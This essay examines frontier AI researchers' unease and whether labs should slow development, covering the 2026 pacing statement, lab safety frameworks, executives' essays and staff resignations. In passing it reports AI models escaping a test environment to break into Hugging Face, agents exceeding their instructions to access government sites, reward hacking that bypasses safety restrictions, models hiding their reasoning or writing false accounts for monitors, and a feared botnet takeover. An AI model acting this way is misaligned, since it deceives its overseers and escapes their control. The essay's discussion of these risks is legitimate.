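# AI researchers' sense of responsibility, and whether their unease should set the pace of frontier labs

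## What researchers at frontier labs fear, and who sets the pace

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Many of their researchers say the work worries them. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of rival labs signed a joint statement on the speed of AI development. In November, people close to OpenAI and Anthropic told the news outlet Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. How much that worry should affect a lab's pace depends partly on what the researchers fear and partly on who sets the pace.

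### The July statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a few paragraphs long and went online on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The signers mainly fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. This has not happened yet, but leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. Capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them, and governments and companies might want to buy time. The signers write that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has a way to slow everyone at once.

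They therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort" to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". Pacing here means slowing progress across all the leading labs, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the labs want government-backed rules that bind every company at the same time, and some way to check that a slowdown is happening.

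The signers want to be able to slow down later if they must, but they do not ask for a pause or a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". ABC7 ran a CNN report under a headline that goes further than the letter, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

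The list had 1,134 names on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). It then grew to 1,171, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 in early August. Some signers are very senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google (alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend).

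OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing a letter that your employer endorses takes little courage, and the list of names doesn't show how many colleagues read the text and declined to sign. The letter is therefore poor evidence of a staff revolt, but given the signatories' seniority, it is much better evidence that worry about automated AI research reaches the people who run the labs.

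The site also carries 76 personal comments, which are less careful in tone. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who has spent three years measuring what AI can do, wrote that the recent pace had still come as a shock. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that safety work would fall behind as stronger models arrive every couple of weeks. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the lab Thinking Machines, gave the more tactical reason that the letter helps create common knowledge. Researchers who privately favour coordination have little reason to push for it if they think nobody at the rival labs agrees, and a public list of names removes that doubt. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government gets involved.

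### What staff told Axios in November

Four months later, the fears were more concrete. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that those models have been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

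Part of the trouble comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it passes a test. More capable models are also better at collecting the reward without doing the task properly, sometimes by bypassing safety restrictions. Monitoring has become harder too. Labs have relied on models writing out their reasoning step by step so that a monitor can catch trouble. The newest models write down less of their reasoning, and sources described some that hid it or wrote a false account for the monitors. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

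Staff are debating what to do with such models. The companies could keep the most capable ones for internal use only, or sell narrower products built on them, for business, science or mathematics, without giving outsiders the full model. Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models. Which option looks sensible depends on what a researcher fears. Keeping a model in-house prevents outsiders from misusing it, but does little for a researcher who fears losing control of it, because the model still runs on the lab's own computers and can still help build its successor. Of these options, only a halt to training would prevent the companies from creating a more capable model.

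Researchers also told Mills they fear that executives will choose profits over safety, and several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. The profits at stake are real. Anthropic had gone public five days before the article appeared, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

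An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. Mills's sources are anonymous and "many employees" is imprecise, so outsiders can't tell how common the view is. But neither company denied that its staff hold it in the replies Mills printed.

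### How a lab makes a model, and where someone can slow it

A lab's pace is how fast it makes its models more capable. It depends on separate decisions about when to train, how long to test, when to use a model internally and when to release it.

**Training.** Work on a new model begins with pretraining, in which engineers use thousands of chips to adjust a very large neural network until it predicts an enormous body of text and other data well. Reinforcement learning follows. The simplest way for a lab to slow down is to start training later. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and said that no specific incident lay behind the decision. Pretraining moved from November to January, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

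A lab can also pause training partway through. In August OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its upcoming models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tried smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that in September the company paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

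Researchers test a model during training and again before release. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff decide which scores would suggest that a model has reached a new tier of risk before they measure it. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, so the company treats a single result as a lower bound on the model's ability. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because staff could not rule out that it was. A lab can slow down by running more tests or by interpreting an ambiguous result cautiously.

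A lab's staff use a new model to write code and do AI research before the public gets it. This stage matters most to people who fear recursive self-improvement, because one model helps build the next. Axios reported that by June, Anthropic's Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Gangwar reported that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI required its Astra model to go through an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company.

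A lab can slow a release by postponing it or by admitting a few customers at a time. On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She said it had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Governments can slow releases as well. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). Nolan reported that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks.

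### Who decides, and what a researcher can influence

Executives and boards make the formal decisions inside the labs. Each large lab publishes a safety framework, a policy on which safeguards, delays or halts should follow particular test results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists as a shared feature a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the protections are ready.

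Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic publishes risk reports that give its reasons for going ahead. Those reasons sometimes rest partly on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must then approve the decision, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

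OpenAI's written rules are stricter about deploying a model than about developing it. If a model reaches the capability level OpenAI calls High, the company promises not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Only at the next level, Critical, must the safeguards also cover development. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law, applies to internal use in only some cases. Yet much of what researchers feared in 2026 could happen before any release. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

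OpenAI has begun to adjust. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a lab should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. These are still the companies' own rules, as Lehane acknowledges, and the companies can change them. In August, OpenAI was already preparing a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

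Staff researchers have no veto over these decisions. OpenAI names only the Safety Advisory Group and senior officers as able to propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. But researchers run the tests and interpret the results, and OpenAI describes the final call on a threshold as "a holistic judgment", so a researcher who can explain why a result is worrying may be able to influence it. Researchers can also report concerns. OpenAI lists "employee escalation" among the ways it learns of safety incidents, and the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised staff an anonymous channel for reporting problems. OpenAI says concerns from its researchers led it to delay GPT-6.1 Astra. If executives ignore them, researchers can still sign a letter, talk to a reporter or resign.

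### Unease, risk and responsibility

Arguments about lab staff and their fears often treat a feeling, an estimate and a duty as if they were the same thing.

Unease is a feeling of worry about where the work is leading, whether or not the person has turned it into an argument. It may not be about any one thing. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, guessed that many people in the labs had "just a general sense of uneasiness" with a lot of causes.

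An estimate of risk is a claim about the world that can be wrong, so other people can argue with it and compare it with test results and events. They cannot do that with a feeling, although a feeling may lead a researcher to run the test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers, among other risks, the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The company says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and from loss of control. How afraid someone is may not match their estimate of the risk. One engineer might calmly put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, while another loses sleep over a danger that, if pressed, they would call one in a million.

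A person's responsibility to act depends on how great they estimate the danger to be, what they can do about it, what would be lost by acting, and who else could act. An engineer who believes a training run is dangerous but has no say over it may owe colleagues a clear warning. A chief executive who believes the same thing can stop the run, and so is more responsible if it goes ahead.

Responsibility in this sense is a duty to prevent future harm, whereas blame concerns harm already done. Somebody who joined OpenAI in August bears no blame for the Hugging Face break-in in July, but may well share the duty to prevent another. When Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "our responsibility starts in training", the spokesperson accepted a duty before any harm had occurred. The distinction matters for researchers deciding what to do about their unease. Those who mainly want to avoid blame can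 do so by leaving the project, whatever happens to it afterwards, but those who accept a duty to prevent harm have to ask whether leaving would make it any less likely.

Few people in this debate deny that the researchers are worried. Some, including Amodei and Pachocki in essays published in 2026, want labs to keep building but more slowly. Others think that researchers who fear the outcome should stop or leave, and still others think that fear should not decide the pace. They disagree about whether the fear reflects real danger, whether restraint by one person or one lab changes anything, what harms and benefits a delay brings, and how a feeling becomes a binding decision.

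## The view that fear is appropriate and labs should slow down while still building

Some people who build frontier models think fear is a sensible response to their work, and that they should continue it more slowly. Among the best known are Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and two signers of the July statement, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Clark argued in October 2025 that fear was appropriate, but he didn't ask anyone to slow down. Pachocki and Amodei asked for a slowdown in September 2026, after a summer in which AI had taken on much more of the labs' own research.

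### Clark's case for fear

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a 2025 speech at a conference in Berkeley, Clark described a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people have turned on the light and found that the shapes are real creatures. He added that many people would still rather believe they are seeing a pile of clothes, and that some spend a great deal of money to persuade others that AI is just a tool.

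Clark's argument starts from his own experience. He was a technology journalist before he joined OpenAI in its early days, and for a decade he watched models gain new abilities as developers trained them with more computing power. He sees no technical obstacle ahead. He calls himself a technology optimist, meaning that he expects very capable AI to arrive, perhaps soon. He is also hopeful about aligning it, but says success isn't certain.

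Developers choose the starting conditions and run the training, but the resulting system is too complex for anyone to have designed part by part. Clark said the labs are "growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand". The systems also show more situational awareness, meaning that they sometimes act as if they know what they are. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released a month earlier, showed a jump in such behaviour in the company's own tests. Clark compared this to a hammer that comes off the production line and says it is a hammer. He wrote in a later note that his argument doesn't depend on whether the model is conscious or only imitating a person. In either case, its makers can't fully explain or predict what is happening inside it.

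Systems like this can also pursue the wrong goal. In 2016 Clark and Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, wrote about an AI agent that had learned to play a boat-racing video game for points. The agent found a spot where it could circle and keep hitting the same high-score barrel, repeatedly setting itself on fire and never finishing the race. Clark thinks a chatbot in training to be helpful poses the same problem. If a friend in a manic episode announced a plan to move to Antarctica, Clark would suggest sleeping on it, but a chatbot might praise the idea.

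The last step in Clark's argument is that AI had begun to help build its successors, by speeding up the labs' programmers and writing some of the code used to train future models. Clark said this was not yet self-improving AI. But a couple of years earlier AI had sped up programmers only marginally, and a couple of years before that it had been useless to them. He said all this together made him "deeply afraid".

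Clark needs these steps together, because a lack of understanding doesn't justify fear by itself. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Ignorance is dangerous here because the systems are powerful, sometimes pursue the wrong goal and have a growing part in making the next ones. The evidence for the last of these has become much stronger since the speech, now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. Clark's argument is weaker when he says that an increasingly self-aware system will "surely eventually" think about how it would like to be designed. He offers little support for "surely", and a few sentences later he says only that he can't rule it out.

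After explaining the fear, Clark asked labs to listen to the public and disclose more. A relative of his wife, a schoolteacher, had told him about a nightmare in which she was stuck in traffic behind a robot car, screaming at it uselessly. Clark thought that labs should spend less time promoting their own theories and more time hearing such worries, because the rest of the world deserves a vote. He urged the public to force companies like his to release economic data if people worry about jobs, data from monitoring users' mental health if they worry about children, and details of misaligned behaviour if they worry about control. He expected a crisis at some point and wanted the reporting rules in place first.

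Clark did not ask any lab to train later, test longer or release less often. In 2025 he was content to let governments and the public decide what to do next. Disclosure gives them the means to demand safer models, though it doesn't make a model safer itself.

### Why the argument turned to pace

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) shares Clark's premise that developers grow AI more than they design it. He describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them. He goes further than Clark in explaining why safety methods may not keep up.

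Pachocki sees generalisation as the core difficulty. A model that behaves well in training must also behave well in situations unlike any it met there, including when it believes that nobody is watching. Labs have two main methods. The first is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well in the average case, but it depends on the training having covered the right situations. The second is to choose training data that encourages the model to think in an aligned way, and hope that this carries over to new situations. But enough further training on very hard tasks can teach the model to adapt that thinking to whatever achieves the goal.

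Since neither method is dependable, labs need to check the results. OpenAI has done this mainly by monitoring the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. If training rewards only the outcome and ignores the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. Pachocki reports that this check has weakened, as staff later told Axios. He adds as a further cause that the reasoning is now mixed with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often has to supervise.

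Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the labs have shared safety standards, which he wants outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce. "Much longer" is vague, and he thinks researchers may yet repair the monitoring. Still, his argument gives a lab more to act on than Clark's, because it ties the worry to something staff can measure. They should slow down as their monitoring becomes less trustworthy.

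In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published six days later on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because the recursive self-improvement that worried the July signers was starting to happen. His second reason was the Hugging Face break-in. It did little harm, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic had had similar but milder incidents, and he asked every lab to act as if the break-in had been its own.

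Amodei proposes that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He rejects the idea that caution always favours delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

He now wants a slowdown, but he saw little sense in the pause that an open letter proposed in 2023 because, he says, nobody then had a good use for the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or cheating, so studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". Current models do misbehave in revealing ways, so researchers could learn a lot from them in an extra year or two.

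This is a reasonable account of why a slowdown is worth more now, but it doesn't show that one was worth little before. The burning boat was far simpler than any model of 2023, yet Amodei said at the time that it "explains the safety problem". He also says a slowdown would make room for public deliberation, among other things, and citizens and legislators could have started that in 2023 without more capable models.

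In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explained why he thinks a frightened person can reasonably keep building AI. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what the builders do, and that it is fundamentally wrong to talk about AI development, as people often do, as if it were like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install. The risk of losing control of it depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

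If Amodei is right, a researcher's fear is a reason to do the work better, and slowing down is one way to do that. But his argument has a gap, because the total risk depends on the choices of every company that can build powerful AI, and a careful lab controls only its own. Amodei knows this, so the rest of his case is about how one lab can influence the others.

### Why fear might be worth listening to

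The best-known philosophical defence of fear as a guide to technology is Hans Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. Jonas argued that older ethics dealt with how actions affect people nearby in the near future. Modern technology can harm people who will live long after its makers, and could even end human life. But nobody naturally feels much for strangers who do not exist yet.

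Jonas's remedy was the "heuristics of fear", where a heuristic is a way of finding something out. People know what they don't want much sooner than they know what they want, so imagining a loss shows them what they value. Jonas therefore held that moral philosophy "must consult our fears prior to our wishes" (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015, *The Heuristics of Fear*). When the stakes are this high, he wanted people to give bad forecasts priority over good ones. But he called fear only "an extremely useful first word" in the search for what is good, and warned against letting it paralyse anyone. Near the end of the book he declared the "headlong race" of progress over but still allowed for "guarded progress", which is close to what Amodei means by pacing.

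Jonas was thinking mainly of slow ecological damage, and his theory only partly fits AI. He thought people had a duty to cultivate a fear they did not yet feel. A researcher who already loses sleep over AI hardly needs that advice, though an investor who thinks mainly about returns might. Jonas also favored the worse forecast, but that doesn't settle what to do when both choices could end badly. Amodei, for example, fears losing control of AI, but he also fears that authoritarian states will build it first if democracies stop.

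Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, adds that Jonas never says who should be afraid or how much, and gives little guidance on keeping fear from turning into despair or denial. Jonas's view also carries a political danger, because he thought people might have to accept a temporary loss of freedom to survive. Franzini Tibaldeo reads Jonas's remarks on tyranny as provocations about what to avoid, but Ferguson points to a passage in Jonas's memoirs where he stands by the need for limits on freedom.

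The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found that laypeople estimated the yearly deaths from a technology about as well as experts did, yet judged its risk quite differently. Laypeople also cared whether people had chosen the risk, who got the benefits and whether the harm might come in a single catastrophe. Drawing on this work, Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* that these are proper moral concerns, that a count of expected deaths leaves them out, and that emotions help people notice them. She cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who had lost their emotions through brain damage. They did as well as before on intelligence tests but could no longer make sensible practical or moral decisions, and in a gambling experiment they took risks that most people refuse.

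Roeser has since applied this reasoning to AI, where it supports Clark's wish for the public to have a say. An engineer may feel uneasy about a training run because billions of people would share the danger and none of them agreed to it. That is a good moral reason for unease, even if the engineer thinks the danger is quite low.

Roeser also thinks experts should heed their own worries and take extra precautions. Her example is nanotechnology, where one survey found scientists more worried than the public. She concludes that the scientists' fears came from understanding the risks, although people who have barely heard of a technology are unlikely to worry about it. Experts' emotions can also mislead them, since enthusiasm for the work, or the need for funding or prestige, can bias their judgment. She suggests that experts correct for this by thinking of themselves as members of the public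 and trying to imagine being the victims of what they build.

Critics have questioned whether emotions help people judge complex risks that nobody can see directly. In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, Roeser replies that emotions can and should inform how people think about distant situations, but grants that they are not as reliable there. This matters for AI because the worst outcomes researchers fear have not happened, so they can only imagine them.

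So a lab needs some way to tell which fears are worth acting on. Philosophers call an emotion fitting if it matches the facts. Ferguson gives the example of a child who fears monsters under the bed, which is unfitting because there are no monsters. Clark's speech is in effect a claim that the danger from AI is real. To be fitting, the fear must also be in proportion to the danger. Even fitting fear can be unhelpful. A diver in trouble may be right to be afraid, but panic makes it harder to surface safely.

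A fear should also respond to evidence if people are going to rely on it. Roeser admits that some fears don't, such as a fear of flying that persists despite statistics showing that flying is safe. Steinert and Roeser call this emotional recalcitrance and, in *Emotions, values and technology*, list it among the aspects of emotion that writers on the ethics of technology have neglected.

Amodei does fairly well by these standards. His botnet warning is about a specific threat, with a rough size and a date by which testers could see whether models are getting close. His change of mind since 2023 suggests that his view follows what the models can do, though so far he has only become more alarmed. Pachocki's worry could ease if monitoring improved. Clark's remark that he can't rule out a model wanting to influence its own design is harder to use, because no experiment could rule that out completely.

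If the labs slow down and no disaster follows, it will be hard to tell whether the fear was needless or helped prevent one. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books highlighted Jonas's point that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists later because things turned out well. Near misses and test results along the way are better evidence of whether the fear was justified than the final outcome.

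### Wanting a slower race while staying in front

The obvious objection to this position is that its holders keep training stronger models. OpenAI published Pachocki's essay three days after releasing GPT-6 Astra. On the same day, it published figures on how fast its own research was speeding up. By mid-August, its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of work by its human researchers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Fortune (2026) reported that the company stressed that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". In June, Anthropic's Amodei published an essay calling public concern about AI justified, and The Decoder noted that the company released Claude Fable 5 the same week.

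OpenAI's figures also show that a restriction can leave the overall pace almost unchanged. In August the company moved Astra into more secure computing environments because of its possible hacking abilities. The Next Web reported that over the following week the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI was trying to secure one model, not reduce its total computing, so this doesn't prove that a real slowdown would fail. But it suggests that a slowdown has to cover the whole lab, because otherwise researchers will find another use for idle chips.

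Pachocki defends continued building partly by arguing that safety research depends on it. Training models on human feedback was central to making early AI assistants and was also an advance in alignment. Chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only once models reasoned in words. He thinks the best case for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI, for instance by securing critical computer systems. But he refuses to let this become "an excuse for recklessness", and says OpenAI is pursuing self-improving AI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, not because he thinks the whole field should speed up.

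Clark had faced a blunter version of the complaint in March 2026, when the journalist Derek Thompson interviewed him for *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (Thompson, 2026). Anthropic had compared AI to nuclear weapons, which the United States does not let private companies build, so Thompson asked why companies should be free to build AI for profit. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that turns out cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that the company's job is to work with the government to remove the dangerous products and sell the rest. That is a fair answer about misuse, but in his own speech Clark feared systems that their makers can't fully predict, and a company can't sort out the dangerous products if it doesn't know what they will do.

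Amodei has a fuller answer, which he calls the "race to the top". He argues that a lab that builds carefully and still succeeds commercially can lead its competitors to be more careful too. They can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and the risk analyses it shares help the public oversee the whole industry. Competition for staff also puts pressure on other labs. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He denies that "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

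The mechanism is believable, and it would explain why a worried researcher might do more good inside a leading lab than outside one. However, the evidence in the essay is mostly Amodei's own account of his recruiting. A rival loses little by copying a published safety technique and may gain customers, but it loses six weeks if it copies a six-week delay. The race to the top is therefore likely to be weakest on pace, and Amodei's own plan for pace relies on coordination between companies and on legislation.

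Amodei concedes another drawback. The race to the top works better for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A lab that releases the best model shows its rivals what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry. Amodei says that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly for six years and made many mistakes, but that its record, including the revenue and commercial lead it gave up, supports the strategy overall. Testing that claim would require comparing the present with a world in which Anthropic had never existed.

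OpenAI has reasoned the same way as Anthropic, which makes the problem worse. Pachocki writes that OpenAI sought far more computing power from about 2017 because it saw no other way to be at the frontier and influence how AI turned out. Each company wants to lead so that it can make AI safer, but its attempt to lead pressures the other to go faster. An agreement to slow down together would ease that pressure, because each lab could keep its influence without speeding up.

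Until there is one, Amodei does not think Anthropic should stop. He calls halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The people making that judgment would be the ones who have spent years, and staked a very large company, on the belief that it can be done.

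## The view that researchers who fear the outcome should stop or leave

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and explained why in seven posts on X. Coxon worked on pretraining, so his job was to make models more capable. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) and "gambling with our lives".

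### Coxon's argument

Coxon considers the labs' safety work real but inadequate given the pressure around it, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Researchers see the hazard clearly and continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. In his account, they believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves. Anthropic's leaders use much the same reasoning to justify building AI. Coxon sees it as the source of the danger, because a lab that reasons this way will keep going however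 frightened its staff become.

He also thinks private companies should not make this decision alone. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), quotes him as saying the endgame "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", a workplace chat program. Coxon added that a solution might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

Some of the coverage made his time at Anthropic sound longer than it was. He told Axios, for *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but only four months at Anthropic. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating how powerful its technology was. He still owns equity in OpenAI.

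Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried about what would come next. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. He was also troubled that models had become harder to monitor and now routinely detect when someone is testing them.

Coxon's resignation is therefore weak evidence of misconduct at Anthropic but better evidence of what people inside the labs believe, since three years is long enough to hear how colleagues talk. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". Several of his former colleagues confirmed this within a day.

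### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied less than ninety minutes after Coxon's post about those private fears. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the rest of the post, in which Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track to". His figure is a personal estimate, and it doesn't quite support Coxon's warning about the end of this decade because it covers a longer period.

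Hubinger's post hardly explains why he stays. In an earlier comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he called Anthropic "very good", pointed to its founders' altruistic intentions, and told readers to bear in mind that he works there. His work suggests another reason. He used to run alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, which included looking for safety mistakes the company might be making. His essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* began as a document for colleagues, and in it he thanks two Anthropic co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, among others, for discussion and comments. Someone who has resigned can publish the same argument, but will find it harder to get the founders to discuss a draft.

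Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors keep the labs going. Anna Wang, who moved to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, said there was not yet a viable scientific plan for the risks of recursively self-improving AI. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the current pace "frankly terrifying".

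Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of getting through alive. Zeteo's writers doubted that staff would do so once the shares were worth billions. But giving up shares or resigning makes AI safer only if it changes what someone else does, so Thomas could be sincere and still reasonably stay.

### Why earlier researchers left

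The best-known precedent is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who left the Manhattan Project in 1944. He told the story in a 1985 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Rotblat had started work on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one and thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using it. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb programme. He asked to go home and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

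Rotblat also described why others stayed. Some were curious whether the bomb would work, and some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan. A few feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let other people decide how to use what they made.

Rotblat joined because of a rival and left when the rival dropped out. Researchers who build AI because a competitor would otherwise build it first could apply the same test, but by that test they should stay for now, since their competitors are still building. Unlike Rotblat, Coxon left while the race was still going on, so to justify leaving he has to show that the race doesn't excuse taking part in it.

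Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 after disagreeing with the leadership about priorities. His complaint was specific to OpenAI. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and within weeks he had joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". He blamed a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He was proud of his work at Anthropic, but wrote that people there often struggled to "let our values govern our actions". He planned to write and study poetry, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it was putting advertisements in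 ChatGPT.

These people left for different reasons, though news reports often list them together as if each departure supported the case for stopping. Leike wanted a lab with better priorities, and Hitzig objected to a way of making money. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023, wanted to speak freely about the risks. Coxon is unusual in rejecting the race itself, and he told his followers that he was leaving the industry altogether.

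### Complicity and integrity

One moral argument for leaving is that people who help with a wrong share responsibility for it, even if it would have happened without them. The philosopher Christopher Kutz defends a version of this in *Complicity* (2000), where he discusses the Allied bomber crews who set Dresden on fire in 1945. So many planes took part that no single crew made much difference to the firestorm, yet it seems wrong to conclude that none of them was accountable for it. Kutz argues that each airman was accountable because he intentionally played a part in what they did together.

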